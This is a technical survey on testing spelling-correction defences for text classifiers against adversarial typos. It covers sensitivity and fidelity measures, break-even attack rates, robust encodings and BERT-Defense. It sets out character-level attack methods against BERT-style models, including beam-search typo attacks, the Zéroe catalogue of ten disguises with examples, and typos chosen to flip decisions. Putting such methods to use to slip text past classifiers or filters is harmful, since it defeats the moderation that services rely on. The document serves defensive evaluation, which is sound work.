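They call the measure sensitivity. Take a sentence s and all n of its variants under one type of edit, s′(1) to s′(n). Run each through the denoiser W, and let V convert the result into the form the classifier receives, such as a list of word or character codes. Then

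sensitivity = average over s of [ number of distinct values among V(W(s′(1))), …, V(W(s′(n))) ] / n

In the toy sentence "a lovely film", dropping one inner letter from "lovely" gives four variants. Suppose the small recogniser restores only "lovly" and predicts "unknown" for the other three. The table shows the word each fallback would then pass on. The background model's guesses are invented.

| Attacker's word | Pass-through | Background model | Neutral word |
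|---|---|---|---|
| lvely | lvely | lively | a |
| loely | loely | lonely | a |
| lovly | lovely | lovely | lovely |
| lovey | lovey | lovely | a |
| Sensitivity | 4/4 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |

The background model is the most accurate here, with two of four words right, while the others get only one. But it also lets the attacker turn the review into "a lonely film". With the neutral word, the only text the attacker can produce besides the original is "a a film", so the attack fails if that doesn't change the label.

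Sensitivity depends on the classifier as well as the denoiser. A word-level classifier would treat "lvely", "loely" and "lovey" as the same unknown word, which cuts the sensitivity of pass-through to 2/4.

Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity on real reviews by picking one word at random in each sentence and generating every permitted variant of it. The percentages are for open-vocabulary classifiers, which use characters or subwords and so can tell misspellings apart.

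| Fallback | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 39.6 | 35.3 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 30.3 |
| Background model | 20.7 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| Neutral word | 17.5 | 19.7 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

When a letter is added, sensitivity is 19.2% with pass-through and 0.8% with the neutral word. At these average rates, about 39 of the 201 ways to add a letter inside "beautiful" would reach the classifier as distinct inputs with pass-through, two or three with the background model, and one or two with the neutral word.

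The percentages are not comparable across columns. With the neutral word, all the swaps of a word produce a single output. The 17.5% makes swaps look worse than additions, but it is high only because a word has so few possible swaps to divide by.

The neutral word has the lowest sensitivity in every column, which fits its lead over the background model. For word-level classifiers, pass-through and the neutral word have the same sensitivity to mixed errors, 11.3%, and the same accuracy under a one-edit attack, 63.2%. The background model has a higher sensitivity, 13.1%, and a lower accuracy, 59.6%, even though it makes the fewest word errors. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity generally matters more than word error rate when the error rates are all fairly low. They tested a handful of related recognisers on one set of film reviews, so their conclusion may not hold for very different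 denoisers.

### Damage to clean text

Sensitivity alone would be a terrible target. A denoiser that turned every text into "a a a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity and be useless. Nguyen and Chen therefore pair a similar measure with one they call fidelity. For each clean text, they collect the denoiser's outputs for the text itself and for ten corrupted copies. If Z is this set of outputs,

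robustness = (|Z| + 1 − number of distinct outputs) / |Z|

fidelity = the average share of words in an output that match the clean text

In the toy example, with the clean sentence added to the four variants, the neutral word has a robustness of 0.80 and a fidelity of 0.80. The background model has a lower robustness (0.60) but a higher fidelity (0.87), so choosing between them means giving up some of one for more of the other.

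The trade-off between robustness and fidelity isn't fixed, however. Nguyen and Chen's denoiser, FiRo, chooses only from dictionary words within one edit of the word it receives. This leaves fewer than 100 candidates at each position, which limits what an attacker can do, but the dictionary has 100,000 words, so FiRo can still keep many rare ones. It scored 0.962 for robustness and 0.910 for fidelity. A version of the word recogniser that outputs an "unknown" marker for words outside its list scored 0.811 and 0.863.

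The recogniser's much shorter list can badly damage ordinary text. Nguyen and Chen gave the recogniser a correctly spelt sentence about Alex Trebek, the host of the quiz show "Jeopardy!", recovering from a heart attack. It replaced "Alex", "Trebek", "Jeopardy" and "recovering" with the marker. A sentiment classifier might cope with that, but a system for finding names would have almost none left to find.

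Ordinary spelling checkers also have trouble with names. Cambrian News, in *The Welsh names most commonly deemed typos by autocorrect*, reports that Microsoft's British English dictionary marked 5,492 of 13,532 baby names in England and Wales (41%) as wrong, including Alys and Seren. The Irish Times (2024), in *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters*, gives a figure of 42% for Northern Ireland. A spelling checker usually underlines the name and lets the writer decide, but a denoiser replaces it automatically, which mostly harms particular groups of people.

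Better models don't remove the problem entirely. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the best language model reached 97.98% accuracy at modernising the spelling of early printed English, but it changed some proper names despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

Correcting "goooood" to "good" can remove a clue to the label. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites evidence that language models can learn to use such spellings as signs of sentiment. Some words also have more than one correct spelling, such as "labor" and "labour", so there is no single form to restore.

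A corrector that fixes errors can also raise many false alarms. Nguyen and Chen tested their corrector on real typos from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Only 51.4% of FiRo's corrections were right, compared with 30.6% for the recogniser with pass-through. The test is harsh because both had learned from quite different text and code repositories are full of odd terms, but a denoiser often has to work on text unlike its training data.

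The damage can outweigh the benefit in other languages. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) tested four language models on rewriting informal text in standard spelling. On Korean, all four introduced more errors than they fixed, with error reduction rates between −11.6 and −19.3. A simple table of common replacements scored 6.4. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old, so current models may well do better.

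How much correction helps also depends on the task, so results on one task don't show how much a denoiser will help on another. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) tested a corrector for Hausa, a West African language. On finding names, errors cut the score from 0.64 to 0.19, and correction raised it only to 0.37. On multiple-choice questions about law, accuracy was 79% on the original text, 78% with errors and 82% after correction. In elementary mathematics, correction lowered accuracy from 79% to 78%.

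### When the denoiser pays for itself

Whether a clean cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let c be the clean cost, g the gain in accuracy on attacked inputs, and p the share of inputs that are attacked. The denoiser loses (1 − p) × c points on clean inputs and gains p × g on attacked ones. These balance when

p = c / (c + g)

For BERT with the neutral word, the denoiser lowers accuracy on clean film reviews from 90.3% to 88.3%, so c is 2.0 points. Under a one-edit attack, it raises accuracy from 45.8% to 75.0%, so g is 29.2 points. The break-even share is therefore 2.0 / 31.2, or about 6.4%. If attackers send fewer than about one input in sixteen, the denoiser causes more errors than it prevents. Using this share to decide whether to deploy the denoiser assumes that all errors are equally harmful.

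The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The first three rows use the one-edit attack of Pruthi and colleagues, and the last two use the stronger search of Jones and colleagues, which could put a typo in every word.

| Test of BERT with a word recogniser | Clean cost | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, pass-through | 0.5 | 22.2 | 2.2% |
| Film reviews, background model | 1.0 | 27.2 | 3.5% |
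| Film reviews, neutral word | 2.0 | 29.2 | 6.4% |
| Average of six tasks, neutral word | 8.0 | 28.7 | 21.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), neutral word | 16.2 | 19.5 | 45.4% |

If the denoiser lowers accuracy on clean text by 8 points, it improves overall accuracy only when more than a fifth of inputs are attacks. In the last row, nearly half of inputs would have to be attacks, a share that few services come close to.

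Even past the break-even point, a denoiser may not be the best choice. On the film reviews, pass-through gives the highest overall accuracy when about 2% to 9% of inputs are attacks. The background model is best from there to about 33%, and the neutral word is best only above that. These boundaries are uncertain because some of the accuracies probably come from only 200 reviews. But the neutral word, though it does best under attack, is probably the wrong fallback for a service that receives few attacks.

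In practice, errors on clean and attacked inputs rarely do equal harm. If an error on an attacked input does r times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even share becomes c / (c + r × g). For the neutral word on film reviews, the share falls to 0.7% when r is 10, and rises to 41% when errors on clean text do ten times as much harm instead. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives loans as an example. A bank may recover money it wrongly lends to an ordinary customer, but a fraudster may already have moved the money out of reach.

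Raff and colleagues use a simpler version of the calculation. They assume that attacks always fool an ordinary model and never lower a robust model's accuracy. If costs are equal, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate on clean inputs to be worth having. Even on these assumptions, which favour the robust model, they advise most companies against building one, partly because of the cost of training. A denoiser is usually much cheaper to train than a robust classifier, so that objection is weaker here. For the film reviews, their assumptions would put the break-even share at 2.2%, instead of the 6.4% obtained from measured accuracies.

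The accuracy lost on clean text is a small difference between two large numbers, so measuring it takes a large test set. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 texts falls from 90% to 88%. If the two figures came from separate sets of texts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.7 points, more than the difference itself. If they came from the same texts, and the denoiser spoiled 30 correct labels and fixed 10 wrong ones, the margin would shrink to about 1.2 points. Even then, with a gain of 29.2 points, the break-even share could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gets its intervals from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test items 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time.

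### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues offer a long checklist for defences of all kinds, and warn that ticking every item doesn't make an evaluation sound. For a denoiser in front of a text classifier, a report should do at least the following:

- State the attacker's rules: which edits, how many, in which words, whether a swap counts as one edit or two, and what the attacker knows.
- Give all six accuracies on the same texts, with the attack run afresh against each system.
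- Corrupt texts from every class, and fix any decision threshold beforehand on separate clean texts.
- Plot accuracy against the number of edits. It should never rise as the attacker gets more edits, and with no limit it should reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.
- Combine attacks text by text, and call the result an upper bound unless the search was exhaustive.
- Try a large number of random edits too. If they find failures that the attack missed, the attack needs more work.
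- Report word error rate and sensitivity for each type of edit.
- Say how many clean texts the denoiser changed, and give the clean cost separately for texts with names, slang or dialect, and for short and long texts.
- Give the number of test texts and a confidence interval for each difference.
- State the break-even share and the costs of error behind it, along with any evidence of how common attacks are.
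- Publish the code, the trained denoiser and the attack's settings, so that other people can try to break the defence.

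## Testing with more edits than the denoiser was trained on

A denoiser that handles one misspelling in a review may fail when there are twenty. To find out, a tester keeps the kind of edit fixed and increases the amount, either by misspelling more words or by making several edits in one word. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of models for Bangla, describes a good procedure for misspelling more words. The tester corrupts 10% of the words, keeps those errors, and adds more to reach 20%, then 30%, then 40%. Each level contains all the errors of the level below, so a drop in accuracy comes from the added errors rather than from a different random selection.

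Even a test for ordinary users should include text with many nonstandard spellings. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that roughly a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling. Attackers can make more edits than that, but people still have to be able to read the result. In *Correcting the Autocorrect*, Shah and de Melo (2020) show one product review at several levels of corruption. With 3.75% of the characters corrupted, it is easy to read. With 15%, "exceptionally bold flavor" becomes "etxcepiionallyy bolg fladvor", and they judge the text very hard to understand even for a person.

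Pruthi and colleagues trained their word recogniser on reviews with an error in every word, so a second edit in the same word would go beyond the training noise. But they tested it against attacks of at most two edits per review, far fewer than it saw in training.

### How errors add up

With the background model as its fallback, the recogniser gets 6.9% of words wrong when every eligible word contains an error. If it misrestores each attacked word with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacked words come back correct is

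(1 − 0.069)ⁿ = 0.931ⁿ

This gives 93% for one word, 70% for five, 49% for ten and 24% for twenty. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the 6.9% is a share of all words in the reviews, including short and very common words that the test did not attack. The error rate on attacked words alone is likely to be higher.

Most wrong words don't change a classifier's label, though. The denoiser would leave an average of about 1.4 of twenty attacked words wrong. If one wrong word in ten changed the label, the label would stay the same after twenty random misspellings about 87% of the time.

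An attacker who can choose the misspellings does much better than random errors. If each word has 20 possible misspellings, and each independently has a 6.9% chance of getting past the recogniser, then 76% of words have at least one that works. The attacker can therefore corrupt seven or eight words in a ten-word review on average, compared with 0.69 from random errors. The true gap is smaller, because misspellings of the same word tend to succeed or fail together.

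Typos chosen by an attacker can also reinforce each other. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier with no denoiser, using 200 Portuguese texts. The attack adds one typo at a time, always the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in its original decision. One typo changed 27.5% of the decisions, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. If each typo had an independent 27.5% chance of success, the figures for two and three would be 47% and 62%. A typo that fails to change a decision can still lower the classifier's confidence in it, which gives the next typo a better chance. A weaker version of the same classifier didn't show this effect, as its figures of 69%, 88% and 96% are close to what independent typos would produce.

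### When the neighbouring words are misspelt too

The calculation for the recogniser assumed that an error in one word doesn't affect the restoration of another. For a denoiser that uses context, that assumption is too optimistic. In "the kitchen is a mss", the word "kitchen" suggests "mess". If the attacker also damages "kitchen" badly enough, "mass" and "miss" become harder to rule out.

*CRASpell* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in Chinese. A BERT-based corrector found and fixed 79.3% of the errors in a standard test set, but only 67.4% in texts with more than one error. Its precision, the share of its corrections that were right, barely changed (97.0% against 96.4%), so the extra errors mainly made it miss typos rather than make bad corrections. The effect may be smaller in English, because most English typos are visibly not words. A Chinese spelling error usually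 replaces one valid character with another, so a corrector needs context even to notice it.

Their remedy was to add one more error near each typo during training and penalise the corrector if its prediction changed. This raised the correction score on texts with several errors by 2.0 points. Adding more than one error per typo worsened performance, which they attribute to too much noise for texts with a single typo. *Improving Chinese Spelling Check by Character Pronunciation Prediction* (2022) describes another remedy, running the corrector twice. The first pass fixes the easier errors, which gives the second a cleaner context for the rest.

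There is also evidence that Llama models rely little on context to recognise scrambled words. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of words and blanked out some or all of the surrounding words. They then compared each model's internal representations of the scrambled and original words. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the two were almost identical. With all of them scrambled, the similarity fell to about 0.5, where 1 means identical. Removing the context made very little difference at any level of scrambling.

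However, every word they scrambled had at least ten letters. A reader can recognise "relatinioshp" without context, because "relationship" is the only English word close to it. Short words resemble many more other words, so an attacker probably gains most from damaging the context when the scrambled words are short.

### One edit in every word

Jones and colleagues removed the limit of two edits per review. Their attacker may make one edit in every word, by adding, deleting or substituting a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters. The first and last letters of each word must stay in place, but short and common words are no longer exempt.

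The number of variants multiplies from word to word. A word with m inner letters allows 26(m + 1) − m distinct additions, m deletions, 25m substitutions and m − 1 swaps. Counting the unedited word as well, the total is

26 × (2m + 1)

or slightly fewer if the word has repeated letters. In their example, "the movie was miserable", this gives 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable". Multiplied together, they make 431,842,320 versions of a four-word sentence. The average film review goes from about 5 million variants under the two-edit rules to about 10⁹⁷. The longest reviews dominate that average, but even the nine-word review about "downbeat darkness" has about 10¹⁸.

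Nobody can try that many, so Jones and colleagues used a beam search, which goes through the text one word at a time and keeps the five most damaging versions found so far. For words of fewer than five letters it tries four random edits, and for longer words it tries only deletions.

They ran the attack on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. They trained the recogniser separately for each task and used the neutral-word fallback. The last column shows their own defence, robust encodings. Each cell gives the percentage of texts labelled correctly, first clean and then under attack. For robust encodings, the second figure is the exact robust accuracy.

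| Task | BERT | BERT with recogniser | BERT with robust encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8 → 8.7 | 89.6 → 53.2 | 83.1 → 80.7 |
| News paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.7 → 10.0 | 80.9 → 30.1 | 83.8 → 80.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 → 17.4 | 87.6 → 52.0 | 85.0 → 81.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 84.6 → 0.7 | 75.9 → 23.0 | 69.1 → 62.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 88.6 → 0.7 | 80.5 → 32.3 | 76.6 → 71.9 |
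| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 71.1 → 1.8 | 54.9 → 21.3 | 59.2 → 49.8 |
| Average | 86.2 → 6.6 | 78.2 → 35.3 | 76.1 → 71.3 |

The recogniser still raises average accuracy under attack substantially, from 6.6% to 35.3%. But that is a weak defence, and on five of the six tasks random guessing between two labels would do about as well or better. Training BERT on randomly misspelt examples did worse, averaging 12.2% under attack.

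The film-review scores form a rough curve with the one-edit and two-edit results of Pruthi and colleagues. Accuracy falls from 75.0% to 68.0% to 53.2% with the recogniser, and from 45.8% to 24.6% to 8.7% without it. The curve is rough because the two papers used different test sets and searches. The 53.2% also overstates the recogniser's robustness, because the beam search never adds a letter to a long word, and additions did the most damage in the earlier tests.

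### Robust encodings

If two words can turn into the same typo, no defence that examines one word at a time can always recover the intended one. Jones and colleagues therefore group such words and replace every word in a group with the same token, rather than trying to recover the original. They train the classifier on text encoded this way.

Typos can make the words "at", "aunt", "abet" and "about" hard to tell apart. "Aut" could be "at" with an added letter or "aunt" with one missing, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". A grouping of words should have stability, meaning that all the typos of a word lead to the same token, and fidelity, meaning that different words keep different tokens. Putting all four words in one group gives perfect stability, but the classifier can no longer tell "aunt" from "about". If each word has its own group, fidelity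 is perfect, but an attacker can type "aut" for "aunt" and have it read as "at".

To find a compromise, they score each grouping. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w, and B(w) the set of tokens that w and its typos can lead to. Let v(w) be a vector with a 1 in the slot for w and 0 elsewhere, and μ(w) the average of these vectors over the words in w's group, weighted by frequency. Then

stability = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

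fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

score = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Weighting by frequency means that confusing a rare word with a common one costs little, while confusing two common words costs a lot. A typo that could come from several words goes to the group of the most common one, and a string that could not have come from any listed word becomes a blank.

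The table shows the scores for the four words with γ = 0.3, the value Jones and colleagues used. The invented frequencies are 60% for "at", 36% for "about", 3% for "aunt" and 1% for "abet".

| Grouping | Stability | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | −1.00 | −0.51 | −0.85 |
| "at", "aunt" and "abet" together, "about" alone | −1.01 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| Each word alone | −1.06 | 0 | −0.74 |

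The middle option wins narrowly. It separates the two common words, and only the rare "abet" can still lead to two different tokens.

Jones and colleagues grouped 100,000 common English words in two ways. The simpler method links every pair of words that share a typo and puts all words connected by a chain of links into one group. "At" and "about" end up together through "abet", although they share no typo. The second method, agglomerative clustering, starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises the score most, stopping when no merger raises it. The chain method averaged 72.7% accuracy on clean text and 70.0% robust accuracy. Agglomerative clustering did better on both, with 76.1% and 71.3%, and is the version in the results table.

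The grouping also makes robust accuracy computable. Whatever the attacker types, each word can lead to only a few tokens, so a program can list every possible encoding of a sentence and run the classifier on each. For 66% of the film reviews there is only one encoding, so the classifier receives the same input for every variant of the review. In the very rare cases with more than 10,000 encodings, Jones and colleagues counted the attack as successful. The same check is impractical for the word recogniser because its output for one word depends on how the attacker has spelt the others, so the tester would have to try every combination of spellings.

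When Jones and colleagues limited the number of words the attacker could change, accuracy on every task reached its minimum at four words, and allowing more changes did not lower it further. However, their guarantee holds only for the kinds of edits they built the groups to handle.

### What the lost accuracy buys

Robust encodings lower BERT's clean accuracy by 10.1 points, from 86.2% to 76.1%, which is a large loss for a service that is rarely attacked. The loss is 3.9 points on news paraphrases but 15.5 on MNLI, where the exact words matter more. On RTE, the robust accuracy of 49.8% is no better than chance, so the guarantee is useless on that task.

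The recogniser with the neutral fallback loses 8.0 points of accuracy on clean text. Robust encodings lose only 2.1 points more, and under attack they are 36 points more accurate than the recogniser. On two of the six tasks, they are also more accurate than the recogniser on clean text.

Averaged over the six tasks, robust encodings label more inputs correctly than plain BERT once more than about 13.5% of inputs are attacked. The recogniser beats plain BERT only above 21.8%, and on these averages it is never the best of the three. On film reviews, where it loses less clean accuracy, it is the best when between about 9% and 19% of inputs are attacked. These figures apply to attackers willing to misspell every word. The recogniser does much better if most attackers change only one or two.

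How much a guarantee lowers performance on clean text also depends on the type of edit. Jones and colleagues built a second set of groups for an attacker who can reorder the inner letters of every word. That attack reduced plain BERT's score from 86.2% to 15.7%, but the grouped version scored 81.4% both on clean text and under attack, 4.8 points below plain BERT on clean text. The grouped version puts words together if they have the same first letter, last letter and set of inner letters, and few English words share all three. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* supports this explanation. A BERT model trained on text with reordered inner letters came close to one trained on clean text, while a model trained on text in which all the letters could move lost information.

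The word recogniser ignores the order of inner letters too, so the number of words jumbled in this way makes no difference to it.

### Accuracy as the corruption rate rises

For other kinds of edit, the whole curve is more informative than any single point. Shah and de Melo trained a Transformer to correct food reviews. They made the task harder by using a spelling checker to turn typos into wrong but real words, so "bought this" might become "booth hits". The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short runs of words match the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

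| Characters corrupted | Words corrupted | Before correction | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 15.7% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 7.5% | 28.7% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 15% | 48.3% | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

As corruption increases, the corrector raises the score by more, but the quality of its output falls. Reporting only the gain would therefore make the corrector look most effective on the most corrupted text, where its output is worst. On film reviews, which were longer and gave the corrector less training data, it raised the score only from 0.41 to 0.42 at the middle level of corruption.

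How steeply accuracy falls depends on the task. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the words misspelt. Average accuracy fell from 74% on clean text to below 40% at the highest rate. On school mathematics problems with keyboard slips, accuracy fell from 61.9% at the 5% rate to 19.1% at 30%. It fell much less on yes-or-no questions about a passage, which are closer to ordinary classification.

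The difference comes from words that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. When character swaps changed a number in a mathematics problem, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when they changed only other words. If a problem contains four numbers, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 34% when each has a 10% chance of corruption, and 76% when each has a 30% chance. A denoiser can't help much with these errors, because "48" mistyped as "84" is still a valid number.

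Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, who ran these tests, also tried correcting the text before it reached the models, with 10% of the words misspelt. A spelling checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on yes-or-no questions with keyboard slips, but lowered accuracy further when the typos were swaps. A 70-billion-parameter model used to rewrite the text recovered all of the loss in one of four conditions and none in the other three. Each condition had only 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little, but none of the correctors helped consistently.

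Light corruption of a short, predictable text is much easier to repair. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) attacked the instruction given to a language model, but not the text to be classified. For example, they changed "Evaluate" to "Evaluane". The attack lowered accuracy by 7.7% of its original value. When the model corrected the instruction first, the loss shrank to 1.6%. Instructions further from the original meaning caused larger losses.

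Training a denoiser on heavier noise can make accuracy fall more slowly as the number of edits grows. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small model to continue number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. When the model had been trained only on clean sequences, its accuracy fell to 50% with 40% of the positions corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it didn't fall to 50% until 90% were corrupted, and it lost no measurable accuracy on clean sequences. Number sequences are far more regular than English, so a text denoiser is unlikely to gain as much.

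A trained denoiser can still work when the noise slightly exceeds its training range. *Trace Reconstruction with Language Models* (2025) tests a model that rebuilds a sequence from several noisy copies. The model continued to make fewer errors than the methods it was compared with as the rates of insertion, deletion and substitution rose above those used in training. Denoising text is harder because the denoiser receives only one copy.

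A builder can't use another system's curve to predict how many edits a pipeline will tolerate. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that very different models lose performance at nearly the same rate when words go missing, but at different rates when characters change. They attribute this to how each tokeniser splits altered words. Replacing the downstream classifier therefore means measuring the curve again, even if the denoiser stays the same.

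## Testing with kinds of corruption the denoiser never saw

A denoiser that corrects twenty typos in a review may still fail on a single missing space, because its training data had no examples of two words joined together. People who want to get past a filter also drop vowels, spell words by sound and substitute letters from other alphabets. A test of the defence should therefore vary the kind of corruption as well as the amount.

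### Ten ways to disguise a sentence

In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) collected ten kinds of character-level attack in the Zéroe benchmark. They chose attacks that people can usually read through, except for the full shuffle, which they added for completeness. The attacks are blind, so a program corrupts randomly chosen words without consulting the classifier. The table shows what each attack does to "A man is driving a car". The examples come from *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021), except the visual one, which is simpler than theirs.

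| Attack | What it does | Example | What it upsets in the word recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Reorders the inner letters | A man is drnviig a car | Nothing |
| Full shuffle | Reorders all the letters | A amn is ginvdir a acr | First and last letters |
| Intruders | Inserts a symbol or space, sometimes several times in a word | A ma#n i*s driving a ca^r | Letter counts, and word boundaries if it inserts a space |
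| Vowel dropping | Removes every vowel | A mn is drvng a cr | Several letter counts at once |
| Truncation | Removes the last letter | A man is drivin a car | Last letter |
| Missing spaces | Joins neighbouring words | Aman isdriving a car | Word boundaries |
| Keyboard typos | Replaces letters with neighbouring keys | A mwn is dricing a caf | Any letter, including the first and last |
| Natural typos | Uses errors from Wikipedia's edit history | A wan his driving as car | Any letter, and the result may be a real word |
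| Phonetic | Respells words by sound | Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar | Letter counts and last letters |
| Visual | Uses similar-looking characters | A māń īs drįvińg a čar | The known alphabet |

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser outputs one word for each string between spaces. It treats "isdriving" as a single word that begins with i and ends with g, so it can't return "is driving" even if the context makes the answer obvious. Truncation is harmful because the training noise never changed first or last letters, so the network learned to rely on them, and "drivin" ends in n instead of g. The encoding has no slot for accented letters, but look-alike tables and similar rules can undo many visual disguises before the text reaches the recogniser.

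Inner shuffling is the exception, because the recogniser ignores the order of inner letters and receives "drnviig" and "driving" as the same input.

The attacks also differ in how much harm they do without a denoiser. Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on three tasks and reported each score as a percentage of the score on clean text. The phonetic attack lowered the score by at most about 10 points, partly because it often left words unchanged. The visual attack lowered it by more than 40 points on a sentence-pair task when targeting only a fifth of the words. Across all ten attacks, the damage grew roughly in line with the number of characters changed.

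### How BERT-Defense restores a sentence

Keller and colleagues built BERT-Defense to handle such attacks without training on any of them. It combines edit distance, which works for any misspelling, with language models that had learned only from ordinary text. One of their test sentences was

"theensuing battls abd airstrikes killed at peast 10 militqnts."

BERT-Defense splits the input text at the spaces and compares each chunk, and parts of it, with the words and word pieces in BERT's dictionary. Its edit distance counts a swap as one edit. "Theensuing" is 0 edits from "the" followed by "ensuing", and 3 edits from "ensuing" alone.

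Each way of cutting the whole sentence into pieces is a hypothesis, h. Its loss is the sum, over all the pieces, of the distance to the nearest dictionary entry. BERT-Defense turns the losses into probabilities:

P(h) = exp(−loss(h)) / Σ exp(−loss(k))

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. If the two readings of "theensuing" were the only choice to make, the split reading would get 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. (The program also has a setting that makes these probabilities more or less extreme.) It keeps up to ten hypotheses, because the spelling alone may not settle where the words begin and end.

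Within each hypothesis, the same formula turns distances into probabilities for individual words. "Peast" is one edit from "least", "past", "beast", "feast" and "east", so all five are equally likely at this stage. "Abd" is one edit from "and", "add" and "aid", and one swap from "bad".

The program then masks one position, and BERT uses the context to estimate the probability of each dictionary entry there. The neighbouring words are still uncertain, so for each of them BERT receives a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings. The program multiplies BERT's probability for each candidate by the candidate's spelling probability, as in Bayes' rule. "Least" and "past" have equal spelling probabilities, so if BERT gave them 90% and 0.1% (invented numbers), "least" would come out 900 times as likely.

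The program uses the updated probabilities as context for the next position. Greater certainty about "least" helps BERT correct "militqnts", and greater certainty about "militants" helps it correct "battls". The program runs twice as many rounds as the sentence has pieces, or about two dozen here.

Finally, it takes the most probable word at each position, which gives one complete sentence per hypothesis. GPT, OpenAI's language model from 2018, scores how natural each sentence is. The program combines that score with the hypothesis's original probability and outputs the winner:

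"the ensuing battle and air strikes killed at least 10 militants."

Even this result doesn't count as a perfect restoration, because the original had "airstrikes" as one word. The word recogniser's output began "tunney battls and airstrikes" and left "militqnts" unchanged.

Keller and colleagues built a second version with rules for particular attacks. It assigns a smaller distance to replacing a character with one of similar shape, deleting a symbol that occurs repeatedly in a word, and adding vowels to a word that has none. For shuffled words, it can use an anagram distance of 2m + 1, where m is the number of characters found in only one of the two words. This distance does not depend on letter order, so "ginvdir" is at distance 1 from "driving".

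### BERT-Defense against other correctors and people

Keller and colleagues took 400 sentences from a standard sentence-similarity dataset and corrupted each in 19 ways: with each of the ten attacks at a strength of 30%, the phonetic attack at four other strengths, two fixed pairs of attacks, and three settings with randomly chosen attacks. They replaced Zéroe's phonetic attack with a stronger one, and also replaced its visual attack, which measured similarity between characters in much the same way as their own defence.

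Against most attacks, the general version of BERT-Defense perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than either the word recogniser or pyspellchecker, a simple spelling checker. Its lead was larger for missing spaces, which the other two could not handle. On inner shuffles, it only matched the recogniser.

The next table gives the average number of edits still needed to turn the output into the original sentence, so lower is better. All ten attacks are at a strength of 30%.

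| Attack | Word recogniser | Spelling checker | BERT-Defense, general | BERT-Defense, attack-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Full shuffle | 16.1 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| Intruders | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Vowel dropping | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Truncation | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Missing spaces | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
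| Natural typos | 7.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Phonetic | 11.3 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Visual | 12.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

The general version has little or no advantage against shuffles, dropped vowels and phonetic spelling, which change many letters in a word at once. The large improvements in the last column come from rules that Keller and colleagues wrote for those attacks. That column is therefore a poor guide to how the system would handle a new kind of corruption, and the general version's scores are a better one.

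For a human comparison, 27 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three examples and then restored about 60 sentences each. The sentences covered nine of the attack settings and unattacked text, with four people working on each. The general version of the denoiser did slightly worse than the people, and the attack-specific version matched them on all three measures. People were better at phonetic spellings and struggled with full shuffles.

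Matching these workers is a somewhat weaker result than matching careful readers. They earned about $3.50 for 44 minutes of work on average, and made slightly more mistakes than BERT-Defense when copying clean sentences. BERT-Defense also damaged some clean text, a little more than the spelling checker did but less than the word recogniser did.

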